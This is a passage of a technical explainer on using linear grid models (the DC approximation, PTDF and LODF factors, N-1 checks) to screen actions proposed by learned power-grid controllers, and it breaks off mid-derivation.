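# Checking the actions of learned power-grid controllers with fast linear grid models

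## The grid, the learned controller and the check between them

A learned controller for a power grid is a program, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or on past data, that proposes changes to how the grid runs. It may propose opening a line, rearranging the connections inside a substation, or raising the output of one generator and lowering that of another. A proposed change can cause an overload instead of relieving one, and the controller's output does not show which it will do. Engineers therefore put a second program, called a linear check, between the controller and the grid. The check predicts the action's effect with a linear grid model, in which the flow on each line is a weighted sum of the power entering and leaving at each point of the network, and it accepts or rejects the action against stated limits. The calculation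 takes milliseconds, but the result can be wrong because the model approximates equations that are not linear.

### Buses, lines and limits

A transmission grid carries power over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). Transformers then step the voltage down for the distribution grids that serve homes and businesses. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) treats the network as a graph whose vertices are buses and whose edges are branches (lines and transformers). A bus is a point where all the attached equipment shares one voltage. Physically, it is a conducting bar in a substation, called a busbar, to which lines, generators and loads attach.

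Power divides over every available path according to the paths' electrical properties, so nobody can send a particular generator's power to a particular customer. When a line opens, its flow moves to the remaining lines. Operators must balance generation with load, keep voltage in a safe band around its nominal value, and keep the flow on each line within its thermal limit. Lines have thermal limits because current heats the conductor, and a hot conductor sags towards the ground. The loading ratio of a line, usually written $\rho$, is its flow divided by its thermal limit, so a value above 1 is an overload.

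Besides meeting its limits now, a grid must stay within them after the loss of any single element. This second requirement is called N-1 security. Suppose two identical parallel lines each have a limit of 100 megawatts (MW) and carry 70 MW. Both have a loading ratio of 0.7, so a check of present loading ratios alone would pass this state, even though losing either line would put 140 MW on the other. An N-1 check would catch the problem, but it requires one more flow calculation for every element that might fail. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) classifies a transmission system's state as normal only if flows and voltages are within "operational security limits".

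On the night of 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a 380-kilovolt double-circuit line to let a ship pass. The neighbouring operators had prepared for an outage some hours later, and E.ON Netz told them of the new time very late. The *Interim Report* (2006) of the UCTE, the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, says that nobody prepared the new schedule or checked it for secure operation. E.ON Netz's dispatchers judged from experience, without an N-1 calculation, that the grid would stay secure. About half an hour after the switching, the current on another line was too high, so they coupled a busbar, expecting the current to fall by 80 amperes, but it rose. Lines then tripped in a cascade, the continental grid broke into three areas, and more than 15 million households lost supply, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, citing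 the UCTE's final report. Both decisions were switching actions that a model could have tested first, although no learned controller was involved.

### Redispatch and switching

Redispatch changes the output of generators or storage but not the grid's connections. It costs money, and *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) lists extra fuel, disrupted generation schedules and compensation to renewable producers. A switching action changes the connections, using only circuit breakers the grid already has. Han and colleagues say these breakers last tens of thousands of operations in many cases, but *RL2Grid* mentions an ongoing debate over how often operators can switch a component without wearing it out.

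The simplest switching action opens or closes a line. A more complex one splits a substation. A typical model gives each substation two busbars, and each line end, generator or load connects to one of them. When everything is connected to the same busbar, the substation is a single bus. If some of the equipment is moved to the second busbar and the two busbars are not linked, the substation becomes two buses that exchange power only through the rest of the grid.

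Suppose lines A and B bring 100 and 60 MW into a substation, and lines C and D carry it away. With all four lines on a single bus, C carries 110 MW and D carries 50 MW, so C is overloaded if its limit is 100 MW. Splitting the bus so that A and D connect to one bar and B and C to the other sends all of A's power out on D and all of B's out on C. C then falls to 60 MW and D rises to 100 MW. This calculation assumes that the incoming flows stay fixed, but the split changes the paths that A and B feed, which shifts their flows and those several substations away. Calculating the size of these shifts requires a model of the whole network.

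Redispatch leaves that model's description of the network untouched, and a switching action alters it. The difference makes switching harder to predict quickly.

### The AC power flow equations

The reference against which engineers usually judge a fast prediction is the AC power flow, the full nonlinear equations for a grid in steady alternating-current operation. Molzahn, Lesieutre and DeMarco (2012), in *A Sufficient Condition for Power Flow Insolvability*, write them for bus $i$ of an $n$-bus grid as

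$$P_i = V_i \sum_{k=1}^{n} V_k \left( G_{ik}\cos(\delta_i-\delta_k) + B_{ik}\sin(\delta_i-\delta_k) \right)$$

$$Q_i = V_i \sum_{k=1}^{n} V_k \left( G_{ik}\sin(\delta_i-\delta_k) - B_{ik}\cos(\delta_i-\delta_k) \right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the active power (the part that does useful work) injected at bus $i$, equal to generation minus load. $Q_i$ is the injected reactive power, which moves back and forth between the equipment's electric and magnetic fields and strongly affects voltage. $V_i$ is the size of the voltage at bus $i$, and $\delta_i$ is its phase angle, meaning how far the voltage wave is ahead of or behind a common reference. $G_{ik}$ and $B_{ik}$ are the real and imaginary parts of entry $(i,k)$ of the admittance matrix $\mathbf{Y}=\mathbf{G}+j\mathbf{B}$, where $j$ is the imaginary unit. This matrix records which buses connect and how readily current passes between them. A switching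 action changes $\mathbf{Y}$, while a redispatch changes $P_i$ at some buses.

Each bus fixes two of its four quantities and leaves two to compute. At a PQ bus, typically a load, $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are given. At a PV bus, typically a generator, $P_i$ and $V_i$ are given. One slack bus has a fixed voltage and angle, and its generator supplies whatever power the balance still needs, including the losses. The solver must therefore find two unknowns for every PQ bus and one for every PV bus. Once it has the voltages, the active power entering a line from bus $i$ towards bus $k$ follows directly. For a line represented by a single series admittance $g+jb$ it is

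$$P_{i\to k} = gV_i^2 - V_iV_k\left(g\cos(\delta_i-\delta_k)+b\sin(\delta_i-\delta_k)\right)$$

Thermal limits apply to current, which depends on reactive power and voltage as well as active power. The common linear model, the DC approximation, leaves out both reactive power and voltage.

The unknowns appear multiplied together and inside sines and cosines, so no general formula isolates them, and programs have to work towards a solution by repeated correction. The standard procedure is the Newton-Raphson method. Collect the unknowns in a vector $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the mismatch between the specified injections and those that $x$ implies. The program starts from a guess and repeats

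$$x^{(m+1)} = x^{(m)} - J(x^{(m)})^{-1}F(x^{(m)})$$

where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$, until the mismatch is close to zero. Each step pretends that the equations are linear near the current guess. From a good start a few steps are enough. *Data driven approach towards more efficient Newton-Raphson power flow calculation* (2025) classes starting points that need ten as ill-conditioned.

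Molzahn and colleagues stress that the method is only locally convergent, which means it is certain to reach a solution only if the starting guess is close enough to one. The equations can also have many solutions. *A Cycle-Based Solvability Condition for Real Power Flow Equations* (2026) notes that several can lie very close together in a heavily loaded grid, and the method may converge to one at which the grid would be unstable. *Robust Power Flow and Three-Phase Power Flow Analyses* (2018) shows how much the guess matters by comparing a new solver with a standard commercial tool on a difficult 13,659-bus test case. The new solver reached the correct solution from every starting guess, while the commercial tool did so from only a few. However, the new solver's own developers made the comparison on a case known to be hard, and programs routinely solve very large grids.

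The AC equations may also have no solution, because losing a line can leave a network that cannot carry the specified injections at any set of voltages. When the iteration fails, the user cannot tell whether no solution exists or the starting guess was poor. A failed AC calculation therefore does not show whether an action is safe, and a cautious check would have to reject the action. A DC model of a connected grid always returns an answer, even when the AC equations have no solution.

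### What a learned controller observes and proposes

*Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a small controller for a test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Every five minutes, the controller receives 324 numbers. These give the voltages and powers at generators and loads; the voltages, powers and currents at both ends of each line; the loading ratios; the busbar to which each element attaches; and which lines are out of service or overloaded, and for how long. A neural network with two hidden layers of 300 neurons converts these numbers into 112 probabilities, one for each substation configuration the controller can choose. The controller acts only when a loading ratio exceeds 0.95. Controllers for redispatch output continuous values instead. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*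 (Shamseldein, 2026) describes one that takes about 700 values from a 140-bus model and returns target outputs for 48 generators.

The 112 choices for one step are the sum of the allowed arrangements at each of the 14 substations. With two busbars, $n$ elements can attach in $2^n$ ways, but half of those only swap the names of the bars, which leaves $2^{n-1}$. Subramanian and colleagues then exclude arrangements that leave a single element alone on a bar, or that leave generators and loads on a bar with no line. For a substation with six elements, two of them not lines, 25 of the 32 arrangements remain. Multiplying the counts for the 14 substations gives more than 23 million possible states of the whole grid.

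Other studies prune the set of actions differently. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) starts from 405 actions for the same 14-bus grid and keeps 203 after removing mirror images. Whichever rule is used, the number of actions roughly doubles with each element added to a substation, and Marchesini and colleagues report over 65,000 configurations for one large substation.

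The number of calculations required is a large part of the case for a fast check. Van der Sar and colleagues report about 65,000 possible actions for a 36-substation grid. At ten milliseconds each, testing them all would take nearly eleven minutes, more than twice the five-minute step. N-1 analysis would add to this, since testing one action against the loss of each line in turn takes 186 further calculations on a grid with 186 lines.

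Much of this work grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, which used a grid of 14 substations, allowed only switching actions, and let controllers simulate an action before choosing it, within a limited computing time. Later rounds, up to 2023, used RTE's open-source simulator Grid2Op, which steps a grid through time, computes the AC flows that follow each action, and disconnects lines that stay overloaded. The grids grew to 118 substations, and the organisers added planned maintenance and an opponent that attacks lines. Van der Sar and colleagues single out one of the competition solutions they survey for not using the simulation function, so testing an action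 before taking it was normal practice from early on, though with an AC simulator instead of a linear model. Grid2Op remains the usual test bed. RL2Grid builds on it, *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends the setting to several controllers that share one grid, and AI4REALNET's project page *AI Competitions* announced a further Grid2Op contest for 2026. Success on this test bed is weaker evidence than it may look because, as RL2Grid's developers acknowledge, random line failures stand in for the exhaustive N-1 analysis that real operators must do.

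### From proposal to execution

A checked controller repeats one cycle. The controller reads the state of the grid, $s$, and proposes an action $a$. The grid model predicts the loading ratio $\hat\rho_\ell(s,a)$ that each line $\ell$ would have afterwards. The check compares the predictions with the limits and accepts the action if

$$\max_\ell \hat\rho_\ell(s,a) \le 1-m$$

where $m$ is a safety margin, an allowance for error in the model. An accepted action goes to the grid. A rejected one gives way to a fallback, which may be the controller's next choice, a conventional controller or no action at all. When a component does all this automatically before every execution, it is a runtime shield. Where the controller only advises, as Subramanian and colleagues intend theirs to, a human operator verifies the suggestion before carrying it out.

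Shamseldein's simulated system runs the following cycle every tenth of a second. The neural network proposes new generator outputs. A linear screen multiplies the proposed changes by a matrix of power transfer distribution factors (PTDFs) and adds the result to the measured flows. Each PTDF is the share of a power transfer between two buses that flows over a given line. The screen compares the sums with the lines' emergency ratings and checks that voltages stay within 5 per cent of nominal. This takes about two milliseconds. A second stage uses a one-machine model of the entire grid to predict how far the frequency will dip over the next second. If either stage rejects the proposal, the generators follow automatic generation control, the conventional method.

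The fallback, doing nothing, deserves as much scrutiny as the proposed action. It is usually safe on a healthy grid, but controllers such as Subramanian's act only when a line is near or over its limit. If the line is already overloaded, doing nothing leaves it overloaded, and in Subramanian's version of the test grid the simulator disconnects the line unless the overload clears within ten minutes.

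### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance occurs when the check passes an action that breaks a limit, and a false rejection occurs when it blocks a safe action. A study can use either the real grid or the AC power flow to determine whether an action is safe, but the AC power flow is itself a model that depends on measured injections and estimated line data. Nearly all simulation studies use the AC power flow, so their error counts leave out whatever the AC model gets wrong.

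A false acceptance causes at least an overload. If nobody corrects it in time, protection equipment opens the line, its flow moves to neighbouring lines, and one of them may trip next. A false rejection can also do harm, so rejecting more actions is not always safer. The harm depends on the fallback. The operator may have to pay for redispatch when a free switching action would have worked, or the overload that prompted the proposed action may persist until a line trips.

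Raising the margin $m$ prevents some false acceptances but also blocks some safe actions. With $m=0$, the check falsely accepts an action with a predicted loading ratio of 0.96 and a true ratio of 1.02. Setting $m=0.05$ blocks that action, but it also blocks a safe one with a predicted ratio of 0.97 and a true ratio of 0.94.

Reported error rates should also state what they are a percentage of, because the share of executed actions that are unsafe depends on the controller's proposals as well as on the check. Suppose a check passes 5 per cent of unsafe actions and blocks 5 per cent of safe ones. If a controller makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are unsafe, the check passes 860 actions, of which 5, or 0.6 per cent, are unsafe. If 400 are unsafe, it passes 590, of which 20, or 3.4 per cent, are unsafe. This calculation assumes that the check has the same error rates for different controllers, which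 may not be true.

### What "verifiable" can mean

People who call a linear check verifiable may be making any of three claims.

Another party can recompute the check's verdict. Given the recorded grid state, line data, limits and proposed action, an auditor runs the same few matrix operations and gets the same yes or no. This catches tampering and programming mistakes but not a wrong grid model, because the auditor uses the same model and will repeat any false acceptance.

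The check's assumptions are also explicit. A linear model assumes conditions such as small angle differences and negligible losses, which an engineer can write down and compare with the present state of the grid. A neural network trained to predict flows has no such list of assumptions. But an engineer who knows that a condition fails somewhere cannot tell from that alone how large the resulting error is.

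The third claim is that the error has a proven bound, meaning that for every state and action in a stated set, the true flow differs from the predicted flow by no more than a known amount. An operator could use this bound to choose a margin that rules out false acceptances across that set. Neither recomputing a verdict nor listing the assumptions supplies the bound.

Published work does not always separate these claims. Shamseldein calls the linear screen a "Constraint Verification Unit" and writes that the safety stack "certifies hard constraint satisfaction", which suggests the claim about proof. But the screen's central formula is a first-order approximation, and the description of the screen gives no bound on its error. The paper does support the claims about recomputation and explicit assumptions, because the screen is easy to recompute and the paper states one assumption of the frequency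 stage, which treats the grid as a single machine and so cannot detect oscillations between regions.

Molzahn and colleagues present a test that can prove the AC equations have no solution. It uses an optimisation problem to compute a lower bound on the slack-bus voltage that the specified injections require. If the bound exceeds the specified voltage, the equations have no solution, whatever the starting guess. Otherwise, a solution may or may not exist. *A Cycle-Based Solvability Condition for Real Power Flow Equations* gives a condition that guarantees a solution when it holds. The guarantee covers active power in a grid without losses, so extending it to the full AC equations would take a further argument.

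## Predicting the effect of a redispatch with linear sensitivities

A redispatch doesn't change the grid's connections, so a program can calculate once how an injection at each bus affects the flow on each line, and reuse the result for every proposal until somebody operates a switch. This requires a linear model, in which an extra megawatt has the same effect whatever the grid already carries. The usual choice is the DC approximation, which describes an alternating-current grid with most of the alternating-current detail removed. Chatzivasileiadis (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)*, traces the name to the 1960s and warns that it has nothing to do with direct-current lines.

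### From the AC equations to the DC approximation

The derivation starts from the AC formula for the active power entering a line from bus $i$ towards bus $k$. A line with resistance $r$ and reactance $x$ (the opposition to current caused by magnetic fields) has a series admittance $g+jb$ with $g=r/(r^2+x^2)$ and $b=-x/(r^2+x^2)$.

Assume first that resistance is negligible beside reactance. Then $g=0$ and $b=-1/x$, and the formula shrinks to

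$$P_{i\to k} = \frac{V_iV_k\sin(\delta_i-\delta_k)}{x}$$

The line now has no losses, so all the power that enters one end leaves the other. Assume next that every bus sits at its nominal voltage. Engineers express voltages per unit, as fractions of nominal, so $V_i=V_k=1$ and the product of voltages disappears. Assume finally that the angle difference across each line is small, so that its sine nearly equals the angle itself in radians. What remains is linear:

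$$f_{ik} = \frac{\delta_i-\delta_k}{x_{ik}}$$

The linear model omits reactive power. The derivation in *Fast Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow through Low-Impact and Redundancy Screening* (2019) uses the same three assumptions.

The linear model's assumptions do not hold equally well everywhere. At an angle difference of 30 degrees, the sine is 0.5 and the angle is 0.524 radians, so replacing the sine with the angle overstates the flow by about 5 per cent. Voltages stay near nominal where equipment controls them, mostly at generators, but Chatzivasileiadis points out that most distribution buses and many transmission buses have no such control. He considers the model good for lightly loaded grids and perhaps good enough elsewhere for a first idea of the flows. A redispatch check matters most when a line is close to its limit, which is also when angle differences tend to be larger.

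### Power transfer distribution factors

The injection at a bus equals the sum of the flows leaving it. Writing this for every bus gives $P=\mathbf{B}_{\mathrm{DC}}\,\delta$, where $\mathbf{B}_{\mathrm{DC}}$ is the susceptance matrix. Its diagonal entry for bus $i$ is the sum of $1/x$ over the lines attached to $i$. The entry for two different buses $i$ and $j$ is $-1/x$ if a line joins them and zero otherwise.

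This matrix has no inverse. Adding the same angle to every bus changes no difference and hence no flow, so the injections alone cannot fix the angles. The remedy is to choose a reference bus, often the slack bus, set its angle to zero, and delete its row and column. If the grid is connected, the reduced matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}_{\mathrm{DC}}$ does have an inverse. Let $\tilde{\mathbf{C}}$ be the matrix that turns angles into flows: the row for a line from $i$ to $k$ has $1/x$ in column $i$, $-1/x$ in column $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and the reference bus again has no column. Then

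$$f = \mathbf{H}P, \qquad \mathbf{H} = \tilde{\mathbf{C}}\,\tilde{\mathbf{B}}_{\mathrm{DC}}^{-1}$$

with a column of zeros put back into $\mathbf{H}$ for the reference bus. This is the PTDF matrix. Its entry $H_{\ell,i}$ is the change in flow on line $\ell$ when one more megawatt enters at bus $i$ and leaves at the reference bus.

Predictions for balanced changes do not depend on which bus the engineer chose as the reference, although individual entries of $H$ do. Chatzivasileiadis explains this by splitting a transfer from bus $m$ to bus $n$ into a transfer from $m$ to the reference and another from the reference to $n$. The reference bus receives and sends the same amount, so its contribution cancels, and line $\ell$'s share of the transfer is $H_{\ell,m}-H_{\ell,n}$. Some papers avoid using a reference bus. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020) defines the factor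 directly for a pair of buses and also calls it the "generation shift sensitivity factor". *A Dual Method for Computing Power Transfer Distribution Factors* (2015) uses a pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists even for the full matrix.

The cancellation fails if the changes do not sum to zero. If a controller raises one generator by 10 MW and lowers no others, the formula implicitly removes 10 MW at the reference bus, whereas in a real grid many generators would share the adjustment. If the extra generation meets a rise in demand, the calculation should also include that rise at the bus where it occurs.

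### The check as an algorithm

Let $f$ be the measured flows, $F_\ell$ the limit of line $\ell$ and $m$ the safety margin as a fraction of the limit. For each proposal, the program carries out these steps:

1. Subtract the generators' present outputs from the proposed ones and add up the differences at each bus, which gives the vector $\Delta P$.
2. Test whether $\Delta P$ sums to zero. If it does not, assign the remainder to the generators or loads that will absorb it.
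3. Predict the new flows, $\hat f = f + \mathbf{H}\,\Delta P$.
4. Accept the proposal if $|\hat f_\ell| \le (1-m)F_\ell$ on every line. Otherwise reject it and record each line that failed.

The last step takes the absolute value because a redispatch can reverse a flow, and a line has the same thermal limit in both directions.

Step 3 starts from measured flows, even though $\mathbf{H}P$ would give a flow for every line, because the model then has to predict only the change. If losses or uneven voltages make a line carry 2 MW more than the DC model predicts, the measured flow already includes those 2 MW.

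Shamseldein screens actions this way and recommends a margin of 10.24 MW after comparing predictions with AC results. However, his printed algorithm compares the predicted flows with the full limits, without subtracting the margin. It also omits the voltage test described in his text. DC factors could not provide this test because the DC model holds every voltage magnitude at nominal. The appropriate size of a margin, and what it can guarantee, depend on what an engineer can prove about the prediction error.

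### A redispatch on three buses

Three lines of equal reactance $x$ join three buses in a triangle, and each line has a limit of 110 MW. Generators supply 150 MW at bus 1 and 50 MW at bus 2, and a load at bus 3 takes 200 MW. With bus 3 as the reference,

$$\tilde{\mathbf{B}}_{\mathrm{DC}}=\frac{1}{x}\begin{bmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{B}}_{\mathrm{DC}}^{-1}=\frac{x}{3}\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}$$

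Multiplying by $\tilde{\mathbf{C}}$ cancels $x$ and leaves factors that are multiples of one third. Of each megawatt transferred from bus 1 to bus 3, two thirds flows over the direct line and one third flows through bus 2, because the path through bus 2 has twice the reactance.

Line 1–3 carries $\tfrac23\times150+\tfrac13\times50=116.7$ MW, which overloads it. The controller's proposed action would move 30 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2, so $\Delta P=(-30,+30,0)$.

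| Line | Factor for bus 1 | Factor for bus 2 | Flow before (MW) | Change (MW) | Predicted flow (MW) | Loading ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 33.3 | −20 | 13.3 | 0.12 |
| 1–3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 116.7 | −10 | 106.7 | 0.97 |
| 2–3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 83.3 | +10 | 93.3 | 0.85 |

All three predictions are below the 110 MW limit, so the check accepts the proposal without a margin. Each megawatt moved reduces the flow on line 1–3 by a third of a megawatt, so moving 30 MW reduces it by only 10 MW. A 5 per cent margin would lower the working limit to 104.5 MW, and the check would reject the proposal. The controller would then have to move at least 36.5 MW.

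The linear check can also wrongly accept a redispatch because it ignores reactive power. Suppose the rating in the example is 110 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a limit on active and reactive power combined, and line 1–3 carries 40 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. The combined loading after the redispatch is $\sqrt{106.7^2+40^2}=113.9$ MVA, which exceeds the rating, so the check was wrong to accept it. An operator could allow for the reactive power by lowering the active-power limit to 102.5 MW, but that limit would be too high if the redispatch raised the reactive flow.

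### Adding N-1 security

To test the state after a further loss, the program adds one term for each possible outage. The line outage distribution factor (LODF) gives the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line, and the program can compute it from the PTDFs. If line $k$ fails after the redispatch, line $\ell$ will carry

$$\hat f_\ell^{(k)} = \hat f_\ell + \mathrm{LODF}_{\ell k}\,\hat f_k$$

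The check passes only if these flows also stay within limits for every $k$ on its list. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of a generator as another change of injection, which requires no new kind of factor. The program must then also specify which generators make up the lost output.

The redispatch on the triangle fails this stricter test. If line 1–3 trips, its 106.7 MW has only one other route, so both LODFs are 1. Line 1–2 rises to 120 MW and line 2–3 to 200 MW. No redispatch between the two generators can fix this, because the load draws 200 MW over two lines, and losing either one leaves only 110 MW of capacity. A strict N-1 check would reject every proposal, including the one that clears the present overload. Whoever designs the check has to decide whether to accept an action that improves an insecure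 state without making it secure.

### Sensitivities at the present operating point

An engineer can also linearise the AC equations without making the three assumptions. Let $z$ hold the unknown voltages and angles, and let $s$ hold the specified injections. At the present solution, a small change $\Delta s$ moves the flows by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\Delta s$$

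Apart from sign, the matrix to invert is the one that the Newton-Raphson method uses, so the estimate is a single Newton step from the present state. The estimate accounts for resistance and for the actual voltages and angles. For example, on a lossless line at nominal voltage, the slope of flow against angle is $\cos(\delta_i-\delta_k)/x$. At an angle difference of 30 degrees, this is 13 per cent below the DC model's $1/x$, so a heavily loaded line carries less of an additional transfer than the DC factors predict. The same calculation can give changes in voltage and reactive flow.

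People use the name PTDF for both AC and DC factors. Shamseldein computes his from the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) at the present operating point, so they are AC sensitivities. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), which describes a controller for a benchmark in the L2RPN series, uses DC factors.

DC factors require the reactance of each line and whether it is in service. PowerWorld's *Power Flow Solution*, a manual page for commercial grid software, likewise lists line impedances among the few inputs to the DC equations. These factors stay the same as load varies through the day, and change only when a switching action or an outage changes the network. AC sensitivities also need resistances, transformer settings, and the voltage and angle at every bus. They describe one operating point, so the program has to recompute them when that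 point changes. Because they are still linear, they can be inaccurate for a large redispatch even when every input is correct.

Control centres get voltages and angles from a state estimator, a program that finds the grid state that best fits noisy measurements. *On-Line Power System Security Analysis*, a 1992 overview by Balu, Bertram and colleagues, warns that planners' impedance data may differ by up to 10 per cent from the impedance of the line as built, and that the error may go unnoticed for years. Such an error would do little harm on the triangle. If the true reactance of line 1–3 is 10 per cent above its recorded value, the 30 MW redispatch relieves the line by 9.7 MW instead of 10 MW. An error that scales every reactance equally would have no effect, since only their ratios matter.

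A wrong switch position is more serious. If line 1–2 is open but the model has it closed, the true change on line 1–3 is 30 MW, three times the prediction. The model must also cover neighbouring grids, because part of any transfer flows through them. Balu and colleagues describe obtaining data from neighbours as difficult and sensitive.

### What one check costs

Shamseldein's test grid has 233 lines and 48 controllable generators, so once the factors are known, a redispatch check without N-1 takes about 11,000 multiplications and as many additions. An AC power flow for the same 140-bus grid has more than 200 unknowns, and each Newton iteration builds and solves a new system of equations for them.

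This saving is irrelevant for a controller that makes one proposal every five minutes. An AC solution that takes 10 milliseconds fits easily in that interval, and the linear model only adds error. The saving matters more when the check includes N-1 security, which requires testing the loss of each of the 233 lines. At 10 milliseconds per outage, the AC solutions take 2.3 seconds, while Shamseldein's controller acts every tenth of a second. The linear version needs about 54,000 further multiplications.

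Larger studies show how much time a program can save by reusing factors. Westerbeck and colleagues, several of whom work for the grid operators Elia and TenneT, ran DC calculations on an Elia production grid with 14,454 nodes. The open-source program pandapower, which solved a new system of equations for each outage, completed about 2,000 load flows a second on 96 processor cores. Their own solver, which updates stored factors, completed 790,000 a second on the same cores and 48 million on one graphics processor. Both programs used the DC model, so the speedup comes from reusing factors and from parallel hardware, not from replacing AC with DC. The graphics processor is only worth using for batches of tens of thousands of load flows, far more than a runtime shield would need to test one redispatch against the 1,595 outages on that grid's list.

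AC methods are getting faster too. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (Artoisenet and Verstraete, 2026) describes repeated AC calculations as a potential bottleneck in grid operation. Its method represents loads and generators by fixed terms in the admittance matrix and corrects the remaining mismatch with injected currents. An outage then needs only a small update to a matrix the program has already factorised. On three grids of 1,354 to 9,241 buses, the method ran 14 to 18 times as fast per outage as pandapower. With gains of this size, speed alone justifies a linear check in fewer cases.

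### Tracing a rejection

The predicted change in flow on line $\ell$ is a sum over buses, so an engineer can calculate how much each bus contributes. Bus $i$ contributes $H_{\ell,i}\,\Delta P_i$. *Superposition theorem for flexible grids*, by Marot, Donnot and colleagues, gives the general rule that the flows caused by separate injection changes add up in the DC model when the connections are fixed.

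Suppose the controller on the triangle proposes to move 90 MW from bus 1 to bus 2 instead of 30. Line 1–3 falls to 86.7 MW, but line 2–3 rises to 113.3 MW, so the check rejects the proposal. The record lists line 2–3 and its factor, which shows that each megawatt moved adds a third of a megawatt to that line. Cutting the transfer to 80 MW would bring the line exactly to its limit. Clearing the overload on line 1–3 requires moving at least 20 MW, so any transfer between 20 and 80 MW passes a check that has no margin and no N-1 test. A neural network trained to predict flows would not provide these figures directly.

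The share of an overload attributed to each generator depends on which bus the engineer chooses as the reference. With bus 3 as the reference, the rise at bus 2 adds 60 MW to line 2–3 and the cut at bus 1 removes 30 MW. With bus 1 as the reference, the cut at bus 1 contributes nothing and the rise at bus 2 adds the whole 30 MW. The total is the same in both cases, so a record can avoid the ambiguity by attributing the overload to the transfer from bus 1 to bus 2.

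### Contingency screening in control rooms

Grid operators used these calculations long before anybody proposed learned controllers. Balu and colleagues trace the modern concern with security to the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. At first, the concern was that one outage would overload other lines. Distribution factors made it practical to test for this while the grid was running, because the factors for a given configuration required no further power flow calculations. *Security analysis and optimization* (Stott, Alsac and Monticelli, 1987) still called on-line security analysis relatively new.

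Linear methods stayed useful because there were so many cases to check. For a grid of several thousand buses, Balu and colleagues count more than 5,000 single outages and millions of pairs, while operators wanted answers within about fifteen minutes. Since most outages cause no violation, programs screened the list with a fast approximate method and ran a full AC power flow only on the cases that looked dangerous. Linear screens checked for active-power overloads. Engineers used nonlinear screens to catch voltage problems, and some of these stopped an AC solver after one iteration. Operators received an alarm listing the lost component, the overloaded line and the size of the overload.

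A linear check on a learned controller uses the same arithmetic as control-room screening, but an AC calculation does not always follow it. In control rooms, the full power flow corrects the screen's false alarms, which takes some computing time, but nobody re-examines the outages it missed. If the linear check is final, its false rejections also go uncorrected. Long use in control rooms is therefore good evidence that the factors can select cases for closer study, but weaker evidence that they can replace that study.

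Stott, Jardim and Alsaç (2009) report in *DC Power Flow Revisited* that linear models are also in widespread and growing use in electricity markets, but caution that reasonably correct flows are "by no means assured". Chatzivasileiadis advises checking the results of a DC optimisation with an AC power flow before relying on them. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* follows this order, using PTDFs and LODFs to propose some of its candidate actions and then testing them by AC simulation. Errors in these factors can make the controller waste a simulation or overlook a good action, but any action they suggest must still pass the AC simulation.

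## Predicting the effect of a switching action

Once a controller opens or closes a line or splits a substation, the old PTDF matrix no longer applies. A program can always rebuild and solve the DC equations for the new arrangement, but an N-1 check would repeat that work for every outage. Formulas that start from results for the present grid avoid most of this work.

### How an opening changes the PTDF matrix

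Opening the line between buses $i$ and $j$ changes at most four entries of the reduced susceptance matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}_{\mathrm{DC}}$, those where rows $i$ and $j$ meet columns $i$ and $j$. The inverse of this matrix, and therefore the PTDF matrix, can change almost everywhere, because the power that used the line spreads over the rest of the grid. In the three-bus triangle, opening line 1–2 leaves buses 1 and 2 with one line each, so all power from bus 1 has to use line 1–3. For injections at buses 1 and 2, the factors of line 1–3 change from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1 and 0, and those of line 2–3 change from 1/3 and 2/3 to 0 and 1.

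Van Dijk, Westerbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Unified algebraic deviation of distribution factors in linear power flow*, write the change in the susceptance matrix as $-b\,\nu\nu^{\top}$. Here $b=1/x$, and $\nu$ is a vector with 1 at bus $i$, −1 at bus $j$ and zeros elsewhere. A change of this form has rank one, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

$$(\tilde{\mathbf{B}}-b\,\nu\nu^{\top})^{-1}=\tilde{\mathbf{B}}^{-1}+\frac{b\,\tilde{\mathbf{B}}^{-1}\nu\,\nu^{\top}\tilde{\mathbf{B}}^{-1}}{1-b\,\nu^{\top}\tilde{\mathbf{B}}^{-1}\nu}$$

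The program needs only multiplications and one division. Closing a line, splitting a bus and merging two buses all lead to the same kind of update. Textbooks usually derive the result for opening a line from a physical argument instead, which makes the denominator easier to interpret.

### The line outage distribution factor

Suppose line $k$ runs from bus $i$ to bus $j$ and carries a flow $f_k$. Let $\varphi_{\ell k}=H_{\ell,i}-H_{\ell,j}$ be the share of a transfer from $i$ to $j$ that flows over line $\ell$. We can model opening line $k$ without removing it by injecting a fictitious $c$ megawatts at its $i$ end and withdrawing $c$ megawatts at its $j$ end. If the line then carries exactly $c$, all its power comes from the injection and leaves through the withdrawal. Neither bus exchanges power with the line, so the rest of the grid behaves as if the line were open.

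The added transfer itself puts $\varphi_{kk}c$ on line $k$, so the right value of $c$ satisfies

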